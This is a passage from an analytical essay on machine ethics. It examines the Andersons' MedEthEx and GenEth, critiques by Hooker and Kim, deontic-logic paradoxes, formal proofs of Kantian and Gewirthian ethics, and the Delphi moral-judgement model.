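Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), give the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that the antibiotic would probably prevent complications, though not severe ones.

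| | Autonomy | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Accepting the patient's refusal scores +2 for autonomy because the decision is fully his own, and −1 for the other duties because he will suffer some avoidable harm and lose some benefit. Trying again to change his mind would spare him both, but it scores −1 for autonomy because it questions his decision. According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

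If the patient's decision were less than fully autonomous, accepting it would score only +1. To be fully autonomous, a patient must understand his condition and the likely results of going without treatment. He must also be free enough of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

### From four examples to a rule

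MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning in which a program infers logical rules from examples. To compare two actions, it subtracts the scores of one from the scores of the other. In the antibiotic case, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy, −1 − 1 = −2 for harm and −2 for benefit. Since ethicists prefer accepting, (3, −2, −2) is a positive example of a preferable action. The reverse comparison, (−3, 2, 2), is a negative example.

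The program starts with the most general rule possible, that every action is preferable to every other, which all the positive and negative examples satisfy. It then adds conditions, such as "the difference in autonomy must be at least 3", until no negative example satisfies the rule. If the conditions also exclude a positive example, the program adds another clause to the rule to cover it and tightens that clause in the same way. It stops when every positive example satisfies at least one clause and no negative example satisfies any.

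The Andersons and Armen supplied four examples with their answers:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, although the infection will probably kill him. Accept.
- A patient refuses medicine that could only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. Accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. Try again.
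- A patient with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple surgery, because depression has resigned him to life as an outcast. Try again.

From these the program produced four clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of the following holds for the differences between them:

- autonomy is at least 3;
- autonomy is at least −1, harm at least −1 and benefit at least −3;
- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
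- benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

In this dilemma, the first two clauses can only favour accepting the patient's refusal, and the last two can only favour trying again. Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The Andersons counted 18 possible case profiles and report that the rule gave the correct answer for the 14 the program had not seen.

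### The eighteen profiles

The scale gives 18 possible profiles (2 × 3 × 3). A patient's refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Accepting it can allow no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient can lose no benefit, some benefit or a great deal of benefit.

Under the rule, the worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. The table gives the answers for the other nine, with an asterisk on the three that the program received as examples.

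| | No harm | Some harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit lost | accept | try again | try again |
| Some benefit lost | accept* | try again* | try again |
| Great benefit lost | try again* | try again | try again |

The answer is therefore "accept" in 11 profiles and "try again" in 7. A worker who accepted every refusal would be right in 11 of the 18, including 9 of the 14 that were not in the program's training data.

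Common sense settles 12 of the remaining 14 profiles. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one that does him less harm, so the first example settles the other eight fully autonomous profiles. The false rumours case settles the profile in which nothing is at stake, and the cancer case settles the three in which at least as much is at stake. Anderson and colleagues describe the first clause as representing a commonsense inference.

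In the two remaining profiles, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would allow harm without any loss of benefit. For instance, a false rumour might lead a resident to refuse a blood-pressure tablet that doesn't make her feel any better but could prevent a stroke. The program's answer was "try again" in both profiles, because none of its examples had forced it to include a condition about lost benefit. Hardly anyone would disagree with that answer when the harm is severe, so the program went beyond the obvious only in the profile with mild harm and no lost benefit.

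The Andersons say the rule supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, because any harm justifies a challenge, while a loss of benefit must be great to justify one. But if ethicists had preferred to accept the refusal in that one profile, the correct rule would have treated harm and benefit alike.

No set of weights can reproduce the answers. Suppose a program multiplied the differences by weights, *a* for autonomy, *h* for harm and *b* for benefit, and added them up. To accept the religious patient's fatal refusal, it would need 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*. To try again with the cancer patient, it would need 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and so 4*h* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together these require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. This is one reason the Andersons chose logical clauses.

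But the result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 for autonomy instead of +2, weights of 1 for autonomy, 1.1 for harm and 0.6 for benefit would give the right answer in all 18 profiles. Weights fail here because the scale puts full autonomy only one point above partial autonomy, not necessarily because of how the duties combine.

### What people had already supplied

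People had made many of the moral judgments before the program started. They chose the duties, the scale and the two options. They took the correct answers from the views of the project's own ethicist and of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in *Deciding for Others*. The program's 14 new answers were correct by the same standard.

A user also has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which may be the hardest part. In the facial growth example, the doctor had to recognise that depression lay behind the patient's resignation. MedEthEx converts the user's answers to its questions into scores, but a person must still notice what matters, as Guarini had to when he described cases to his network.

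Having only two options can also distort the verdict. The resident who refused her tablet because she wrongly thought the home was running out did not make a fully autonomous decision. If missing the dose would make her only slightly less comfortable, MedEthEx would still recommend accepting her refusal, as it did for the patient who believed the rumours. Most people would correct her mistake first and then respect whatever she decided, but MedEthEx would presumably count that as trying again, and therefore as the wrong answer.

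The Andersons connect their method with Rawls's reflective equilibrium. But Rawls's method also allows people to revise their judgements about cases when a principle gives them reason to. The training of MedEthEx changed only the rule and kept the verdicts fixed.

The Andersons accept that the rule was implicit in the ethicists' judgements and claim only that nobody had stated it explicitly. Buchanan and Brock had already argued, however, that a patient needs to be more competent to refuse a treatment when the expected harm is greater. Their principle differs in that it concerns whether a patient is competent to decide, while the Andersons begin with a competent one, but it contains the idea that doctors should examine a refusal more closely when it is more dangerous. MedEthEx is good evidence that a program can turn a pattern in experts' verdicts into a short, exact rule that a nurse could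 learn or dispute, but weak evidence that a program can discover moral truths the experts didn't know.

### EthEl and GenEth

The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report. Calling a supervisor replaces the option of trying again. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to develop, and does the same for the benefit. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient or calling the supervisor, and it acts once the rule favours either step. The Andersons later put an ethical principle for reminders into a robot, although they acknowledged in Scientific American that the robot had only a few options.

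The figures the doctor enters don't include the patient's reasons for refusing. Under the original rule, a fully autonomous refusal stands however severe the harm, so a system that calls for help as the harm builds up presumably treats every refusal as less than fully autonomous. This is a sensible precaution, since the machine can't find out her reasons but the supervisor can ask her. However, it removes the protection the original rule gave to a patient whose refusal was fully autonomous.

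The Andersons' next program did not start from a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes an analyser into which an ethicist enters cases one at a time, naming the features that matter in each. If she gives different answers to two cases with the same profile, the program detects a contradiction, and she has to add a feature or a finer degree of an existing one. For example, she might want a car to take control from a driver who is speeding for no reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. She can distinguish the two by adding the prevention of imminent harm to people as a feature. This is a better example of learning from formalisation than the MedEthEx rule, because the ethicist finds out what her own judgement depended on.

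GenEth produced a rule with five clauses from six driving cases. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. These clauses conflict if a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane, while the automatic control would stay in lane and hit the child. The first clause makes it preferable for the automatic control to take over, and the second makes it preferable not to, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the rule. If an ethicist entered this case, the rule would have to be corrected. Until then, it is guaranteed to be consistent only for its training cases, although the Andersons had considered consistency more important than completeness.

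To test GenEth's rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminders to take medicine, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine is intelligent by comparing it with a person. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

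The ethicists' agreement with the program is less impressive than it sounds, because 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases. For those questions, the test could only show whether the ethicists agreed with the answers the program had been trained on. One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The most contested dilemma was refused treatment, the subject of the original discovery. The Andersons thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would probably work, but the ethicists would no longer have to notice those features themselves.

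### Whether ethicists' intuitions are enough

All these programs depend on verdicts from ethicists. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), admire the Andersons' work but reject this dependence. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, and they cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details affected people's intuitions. They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's, though they admit that the review they cite for this mainly concerns whether ethicists live up to their beliefs. Finally, the method doesn't help where ethicists disagree, although one hope for machine ethics was that it would resolve dilemmas that people can't.

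The Andersons had considered the problem of disagreement in 2009, and replied that describing a dilemma precisely might resolve the disagreement, or at least reveal what it was about. They added that people should probably keep machines out of activities on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to act anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This is a serious difficulty for a car about to crash, but less so for a care robot that can call a nurse.

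In *GenEth* (2018), a journal version of the earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson still expected ethicists to reach a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines. In 2021, Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos interviewed the Andersons, and the four published the conversation as *Towards Moral Machines*. Michael Anderson argued that ethics has experts, as any academic discipline does, and that most people's intuitive decisions are partial and inconsistent. Susan Anderson added that, for the foreseeable future, machines will work in particular domains that have a limited number of relevant features, so ethicists can teach them a suitable principle from selected cases.

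She had also come to think that driverless cars could follow the majority's view of what to do in a crash, if this persuaded the public to accept cars that would kill fewer people. The Andersons had long opposed letting machines act alone where lives were at stake, because ethicists disagree about how to weigh the factors involved. The change makes their position more practical, but they no longer require a consensus of ethicists in one of the most dangerous domains.

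Neither side has good direct evidence about expertise. The GenEth test suggests that ethicists mostly agree about simple cases, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### Two accounts of autonomy

Hooker and Kim also think that the Andersons mishandle autonomy. They imagine a company that uses false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and benefits 10,000 stockholders by one point each. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. With a single stockholder, −2 would be enough, yet the manager's autonomy is surely worth the same in both cases.

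This would be a good objection to a program that added up the scores, but the Andersons used logical clauses. In MedEthEx, a difference of 3 in autonomy is enough to make accepting preferable, however much harm results. A similar clause could protect the manager against any number of stockholders.

Their other example raises a better question about what the autonomy score measures. A patient refuses medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. The Andersons hold that the machine should not notify the supervisor, because the small benefit doesn't justify overriding the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the supervisor violates her autonomy. She may not want the supervisor to know, but the message doesn't stop her from doing anything she has decided to do.

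Their alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action belongs to a plan of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A programmer checks the plan behind each of the machine's rules against three principles, without asking ethicists for verdicts.

The generalisation principle requires that the agent's reasons could still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. A man wants a new watch and can get away with stealing one, so he steals it. If everyone in his position did so, the shop would lock its watches up and he could no longer get away with it. In simplified notation, an agent *a* must be able to believe rationally that the following is possible:

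C(*a*) and A(*a*) and, for every *x*, if C(*x*) then A(*x*)

C stands for the conditions that serve as reasons and A for the action. The thief can't rationally believe this, so his plan is unethical.

The joint autonomy principle forbids a plan if the agent has to believe it interferes with other people's plans. Suppose a woman plans to cross the street once no cars are coming. Pulling her back when the road is clear interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one.

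Under the utilitarian principle, the agent must then choose, from the plans that satisfy the other two principles, one she can rationally believe will do the most good. In the medical example, the machine should notify the supervisor because this does slightly more good and breaks neither of the other principles. If the patient would lose some privileges as a result, the machine would need her informed consent, and she must have had a realistic alternative to giving it.

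This account explains why consent matters, which a score of −1 does not. But it leaves much to judgement. An ambulance driver who uses his siren to avoid being late for his boss can make his plan pass the generalisation test by describing his reasons very narrowly, so somebody has to work out his real reasons. Somebody also has to decide what counts as interference, a concept Hooker and Kim don't analyse further. They say their method needs human judgement only in matters of fact.

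The definition of autonomy is not a matter of fact in that sense. Suppose a care-home resident asks the robot not to tell anyone that she has stopped taking her sleeping tablets. If the robot tells the manager, she can still do everything she planned, so by Hooker and Kim's definition it has respected her autonomy. Many people would disagree. Hooker and Kim could answer that her wish for privacy is only a preference, or that some other principle protects it. But to learn whether their definition leaves out something important, they would have to consider people's judgements about cases like hers, which is the kind of evidence they wanted to do without.

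## What logic and proof software have shown about moral theories

Hooker and Kim hoped to test plans of action without asking anyone to judge a case. Logicians have one such test, which is checking for contradictions. This can find them even among ordinary statements that nobody would suspect.

### Jones and his neighbours

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. Jones's neighbours need help, and these sentences describe his situation:

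- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

Jones is behaving badly, but nothing seems wrong with the sentences. They look consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The trouble appears when somebody writes them in standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, this logic adds to ordinary logic the symbol O, for "it ought to be that", and a few principles, including these:

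O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

Op → ¬O¬p

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The principle about conditionals is that if p and "if p then q" both ought to be true, then q ought to be true. The other principle is that obligations never conflict.

With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", Chisholm's sentences become Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The contradiction takes five steps:

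1. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot), by the principle about conditionals.
2. Og → Ot, because O(g → t) is true.
3. Ot, because Og is true. Jones ought to tell them.
4. O¬t, because ¬g → O¬t and ¬g are both true. Jones ought not to tell them.
5. ¬O¬t, from Ot and the principle that obligations never conflict. This contradicts step 4.

The logic therefore rules out a situation that arises whenever somebody neglects a duty and still has to limit the damage. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for an obligation that applies because someone has broken another one, such as the duty to apologise for hurting a friend.

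Chisholm's two conditionals have different forms in this translation. Giving them the same form is an obvious remedy, but it makes one of them redundant. In this logic, a conditional with a false first part counts as true. If Jones goes, then "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" and "if Jones does not go, he tells them" are both true. So if the sentence about not going becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og. If the sentence about going becomes g → Ot instead, it follows from the fact that Jones does not go, and so does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down".

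Dropping the principle that obligations never conflict doesn't help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that Jones would still have both obligations, and that in any logic in this family a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

### What logicians changed

Almost all logicians now accept that "if he does not go, he ought not to tell them" isn't a combination of the logic's "if" and its "ought". Many replaced it with a conditional obligation, O(q | p), meaning "given p, it ought to be that q". To interpret it, they rank the possibilities from best to worst. For Jones, a natural ranking is:

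| | Tells them | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Goes | best | second best |
| Does not go | worst | third best |

O(t | g) is true because, if Jones goes, it is better that he tells them. O(¬t | ¬g) is true because, if he doesn't go, it is better that he says nothing. He ought to go because he goes in the best possibility. These obligations are consistent with his staying home, and none of the four sentences follows from the others.

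However, this doesn't tell Jones what to do now. The fact that he isn't going doesn't imply that he ought to say nothing, because in the best possibility he still goes and tells them. Other logicians allow that inference, but it has an awkward result in an example James Forrester published in 1984, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. If the inference is always valid, the fact that Doe is going to kill her obliges him to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that the two kinds of conditional obligation each have virtues but capture only part of the concept.

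A common compromise is to allow the inference only once the fact is settled. While Jones can still catch the last bus, he ought to go and to tell them he is coming, but once the bus has left, he ought to say nothing. According to *On Chisholm's paradox*, people have learned from the puzzle that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, not on what happens in a perfect world.

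José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic that separates ideal obligations from actual ones. Suppose you have promised to help a friend on Friday and have decided not to. Ideally, you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but actually you ought to apologise. Separating the two kinds of obligation avoids a contradiction between apologising and not apologising. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide you when you can't meet both. *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) also gives a counterexample showing that one of the conditions in Carmo and Jones's original paper may conflict with the others.

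### Robots that prove their actions are permitted

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated, matter for robots that reason in deontic logic because robots sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. For example, a care-home robot ought to bring the tablets at eight, and if it is late, it ought to tell the nurse.

In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that robots should take only actions they can prove are permissible under an ethical code. People would choose the code and write it in deontic logic, and the robot would have to be able to explain its proofs in ordinary English. In their example, one hospital robot looks after a patient on life support and another a patient who needs very expensive pain medication. A harsh utilitarian code would have the robots end the life support and delay the medication. The team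 used proof software to show that a more humane code would lead to the outcome people wanted.

The proof takes the code, the available actions and the value of each outcome as given, so it shows that this code leads to this outcome, not that the code is right. But the formal version does make clear that the outcome depends on both robots, which a reader of the code might miss. Checking that each rule sounds humane is therefore not enough.

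Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, argue that this approach has contrary-to-duty problems and that accepting them is potentially dangerous. In standard deontic logic, for example, Jones's situation leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows. A robot in Jones's position could therefore prove that any action was permitted, including switching off the life support.

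Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised a more complicated principle in 2017, the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause harm that one foresees but doesn't intend. In their version, roughly, an action must meet these conditions:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects outweigh its bad effects by a set amount;
- the agent intends good effects and no bad ones;
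- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's software applied the doctrine of double effect to a runaway trolley. It proved that the doctrine's conditions allow an agent to switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, but not to push someone in front of it to stop it. Oesterheld had doubted that anyone could state such distinctions precisely for every kind of agent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did so for an agent whose intentions are already recorded.

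Formalising the doctrine of double effect also shows how much its verdicts depend on how events are described. An agent who pushes a man in front of the trolley could say that he needs the man's body to block the track, and that the death is only a side effect. If a designer enters "the man's body stops the trolley" and "the man dies" as separate events, a program might also classify the death as a side effect. The designer has to decide which events are too closely connected to separate, and she can't work that out from the words "means" and "side effect".

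### Kant's universal-law test

Kant offered a way to judge any plan, whether or not it causes harm. He said people should act only on a maxim they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is a plan together with its purpose, such as "I will make a false promise to Jan to get money for travel". The test looks easy to program because it doesn't refer to any particular action and seems to require only a search for contradictions.

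*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers several ways to program Kant's categorical imperative. In the simplest, the machine checks whether the universal version of a maxim is consistent. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that such a test may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. "Everyone who needs money makes false promises" leads to a contradiction only with added common-sense assumptions, such as that people stop believing promises that are usually false and don't lend to borrowers they disbelieve.

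Common sense has exceptions. For example, a lender may not care whether she believes a borrower if he leaves his car with her as security. The machine would therefore need a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Powers also considered a version modelled on belief revision, in which people adjust their beliefs when a new one doesn't fit. A new maxim would then have to fit the machine's existing maxims, but this doesn't explain where the original ones came from.

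Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, states the common-sense facts explicitly. Olson also had to decide what Kant meant by a contradiction, because philosophers disagree. Some think the action must become inconceivable, as promising would if nobody kept promises. Others think it must conflict with people's natural purposes. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who ask whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. This reading deals better with violence, because murder would still be conceivable if everyone did it, but killing a rival for a job would be a poor way to get the job if other candidates would then kill you.

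In Olson's main example, Karli wants to make the false promise to Jan. The proof relies on these facts:

- somebody else also wants money for travel;
- a promise to repay gets someone the money only if the other person believes it;
- people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Suppose Karli wills both her maxim, to make a false promise to get money, and its universal version. In the universal version, the other person who wants money also makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises and Karli's promise can't get her the money. But in willing her maxim, she takes the promise to be a way of getting it. She therefore wills both that the promise works and that it doesn't, so the maxim is impermissible. Similar proofs show that Karli may not murder a rival to get a job, or refuse to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. A surgeon, however, may cut a willing patient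 to save her life, because that would still work if every surgeon did it. A machine whose only rule was "do not harm" would need an exception for surgery.

The reasoning about Karli is valid, but the premise about when people believe promises is much too strong. If the machine is given the fact that one person has made a false promise to repay a loan, it follows that nobody believes any such promise. An honest promise then can't get anyone a loan either, so the test forbids honest borrowing too. Olson recognises the underlying problem and cites Powers's point that promising survives the occasional broken promise. The logic can express "all" and "some" but not "few" or "most", which Olson plans to add.

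Another of Olson's rules is that anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. This seems reasonable when it implies that a traveller who wills a journey also wills buying the ticket. But the rule also implies that if switching a trolley to another track will certainly kill someone, anyone who wills the switch wills the death. A designer who treated willing as intending could then never use the doctrine of double effect when the harm was certain. Both rules sound plausible in prose, so a reader could easily accept them together.

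In 2009, Ryan Tonkens raised a different worry about consistency, arguing that building a Kantian machine may itself violate Kant's ethics. A moral agent in Kant's sense must be rational and free, so a machine that wasn't free wouldn't be one. But if engineers built a rational and free machine to serve people, they would be treating it merely as a means, which Kant forbids.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to build a full Kantian agent, but an engineer can settle for less. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) accepts that rule-following machines neither discover their rules nor follow them for the sake of the moral law, and leaves both to the designer. Sanwoolu (2025) likewise argues that a machine can be aligned with Kantian principles without being a moral agent in Kant's sense.

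### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from the mere fact that people act for purposes. In outline, his argument is:

- I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
- I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
- My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
- I therefore have a right to them.
- Every agent therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

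Gewirth claimed that the final step, from "I" to "every agent", relies on logic alone and not on a universal moral principle. Philosophers have argued about his reasoning for decades.

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) wrote Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, proof-assistant software that checks every step of a formal proof. They combined an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic, which avoids Chisholm's contradiction, with David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I", whose reference depends on the speaker.

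The argument was not valid as it stood. In the comments to the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, they explain which premises they had to add. The important ones are roughly these:

- If something is possible, and is good for an agent almost by definition, it ought to come about.
- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state of affairs is not possible.

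With these premises and a few others, Isabelle verified the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The researchers also used a program to search for a small imaginary world in which all the axioms are true, and it found one, so the axioms are consistent. This check is worth making because in 2016 Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported an inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's famous argument for the existence of God. But the imaginary world contains only one individual, which makes it a poor test of what people owe each other.

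*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which describes the wider project, calls the faults that the software helped find and fix "minor". They may be minor to a logician, but some of the added premises matter a great deal to anyone who doubts Gewirth's conclusion.

The premise about goodness introduces the word "ought" into a proof that until then concerns only what agents value and need. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work, and they describe the obligation as instrumental, meaning that it serves the agent's own purposes. But they use the same symbol for other people's obligation not to interfere. A critic could say that "I ought to protect my freedom, given what I want" and "you ought to leave my freedom alone" use "ought" in different senses. Hansson had warned about merging concepts in this way, and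 here a critic can point to the line where it happens.

The premise also covers every agent from every agent's standpoint. From my standpoint, it implies that your necessary goods ought to come about as well as mine. An egoist would accept this about their own goods but reject it about other people's. The proof file contains a weaker theorem, that each agent can claim the right for itself, and a stronger one, that each agent must grant it to all. The weaker theorem needs the premise only for the agent who is speaking, but the proof of the stronger one uses it for every agent. Gewirth was right that the final generalisation is a matter of logic, but in this version much of the generality is already in the premise.

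The premise about interference is wrong in one direction. It reasonably implies that if somebody successfully interferes with Ada's well-being, she can no longer have it. But it also implies that if Ada can't have well-being, somebody must be interfering with it, even when the cause is a landslide or an incurable illness. The proof appears to need this second implication, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows someone to replace a statement inside an obligation with an equivalent one, but not, in general, with one that merely follows from it.

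The mistake could have practical effects, because Kornai proposed in 2014 that Gewirth's principle could be used to constrain advanced AI. A machine that used this definition of interference would look for someone responsible after every landslide.

### Whether the formula means what the theory means

Isabelle can check that the conclusion follows from the premise about interference, but not whether that premise describes interference. This limit matters more as proofs become easier to produce. By 2019, automated tools had suggested some of the intermediate steps in Gewirth's proof, and language models can now write formal proofs. The slow part is working out whether the formal sentences mean what the moral theory means.

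Olson's result about helping others shows how easily a translation can go wrong. In words, the result is that Karli must help somebody. The formula is:

Obl(For(Karli helps somebody, Karli has time for leisure))

"Obl" stands for "it is obligatory", and "For" links an action to its purpose. The formula therefore means that Karli is obliged to help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*, which no Kantian would accept. The mistake comes from Olson's definition of obligation, by which doing something for a purpose is obligatory whenever refraining from it for that purpose is impermissible. This kind of definition works in logics that ignore purposes. Here, because Karli may not refuse to help for the sake of leisure, it follows that she must help for the sake of leisure. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is not the claim in the English summary, which is good ethics.

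Language models could also help to state the maxim before the proof begins. Olson leaves this step to people and admits that this is a serious limitation. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder, but a maxim worded that way might pass the test. O'Neill and the philosopher Barbara Herman have argued that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. Sanwoolu suggests that the categorical imperative could guide people in creating maxims for AI systems and testing whether those maxims can be universal. Having a language model word the maxims would save designers a great deal of work, but its wording could determine whether a maxim passes.

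The same risk arises if a language model translates a whole moral argument for a proof assistant. When a proof fails, the easiest fix is often to strengthen a premise or weaken the conclusion, and the proof assistant will accept either change. Someone who sees only that the proof succeeded won't know that the argument has changed.

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers can implement general moral guidelines only in a reduced form, preferably limited to one clear interpretation. One response is to use more than one logic, as *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) calls for in formal reasoning. In ethics this would help to show whether a conclusion depends on the theory or, like the contradiction about Jones, on the notation.

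Fuenmayor and Benzmüller judge their axioms partly by what else the axioms imply. A translator could do this systematically by writing down the answers to some easy cases before starting the proof, such as that honest borrowing is permissible and that a landslide is not interference. She could also give the formulas and a key to the symbols to someone who hasn't read the original argument and ask for a translation back into English. If the translation was "Karli must help people so that she can have some leisure", she would know that something had gone wrong.

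## Whether systems that learn from language escape the objection

A proof assistant can check a moral theory only after somebody has written the theory down. Large language models give moral verdicts without that step. Developers train these neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and a model's answers depend on billions of learned numbers called weights. If a nurse asks one whether a care robot should accept a resident's refusal to take tablets, it will give a verdict and reasons. The developers have probably given the model some principles, but nobody has written a complete moral code from which the verdict follows.

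Such models separate two claims that are easy to run together:

- nobody can write morality down as a short, readable code that gives the right answer in every case;
- no computation can judge moral cases well.

McDowell argued only against codes, while Purves and his colleagues needed the broader claim about computation. A language model is a computation, so one that judged new cases well would be strong evidence against the broader claim. It would not refute McDowell, because nobody could read its weights as a code (one of the smaller models described below has 11 billion). It would not prove him right either, since there might be a short code that nobody has found.

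Much therefore depends on how well the models judge, and researchers usually measure this by comparing a model's verdicts with people's.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online and invited visitors to type in almost any situation for it to judge. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements by online workers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi called helping a friend good and helping a friend spread fake news bad. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

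On examples it had not seen, Delphi agreed with the workers 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. The team's fuller assessment four years later, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also describes 259 situations they wrote to test the effect of added context. When the context changed people's judgement, Delphi's changed in the same direction every time, and by a matching amount in 74.5 per cent of cases. This is the behaviour one would look for given Dancy's examples of reasons changing direction, and Delphi produced it without a list of exceptions.

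Delphi also needed few examples, already reaching 86.9 per cent with a thousandth of the training data, or roughly 1,700 judgements. Jackson, Pettit and Smith might take this as a sign that right actions share a pattern small enough to learn. But Delphi started from a model already trained on a great deal of English text, so it may have learned much of the pattern before it was trained on any of the workers' verdicts.

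Visitors soon found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's answers rated it okay to spend 15 million dollars on one's children's Christmas presents, and wasteful only at 15 billion. People also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the institute added a disclaimer within days. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers said that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. An accuracy of 92.8 per cent means a disagreement in about one answer in 14, and the figure doesn't show whether those answers were debatable or appalling.

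### The weight of an ox

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argued that better accuracy would not solve Delphi's problems. Some of its judgements were not moral ones. For example, Delphi classed it as bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but wrongs nobody.

Talat and colleagues mainly disputed the claim that Delphi was descriptive, meaning that it only reported what people think. They replied that answering "it's wrong" to a new question amounts to telling somebody what to do. Such a program then treats the typical opinion as the correct one. Averaging guesses works for the weight of an ox, as Francis Galton reported in 1907 after studying the entries in a contest, because anyone can check the weight. Moral opinions can't be checked that way, and the typical opinion may be a prejudice, as it is about Roma in parts of Europe. Talat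 and colleagues called the result "populism without democracy", since nobody whose opinion went into the model can debate its verdicts or answer for them.

The comparison with the ox shows that Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent measures agreement, not correctness. It doesn't show that Delphi was wrong about the bear or the fake news, where almost everybody would agree with it. The complaint about debate is harder to answer, because a nurse who dislikes a written rule can object to its wording, but Delphi's 11 billion weights contain no wording for her to object to.

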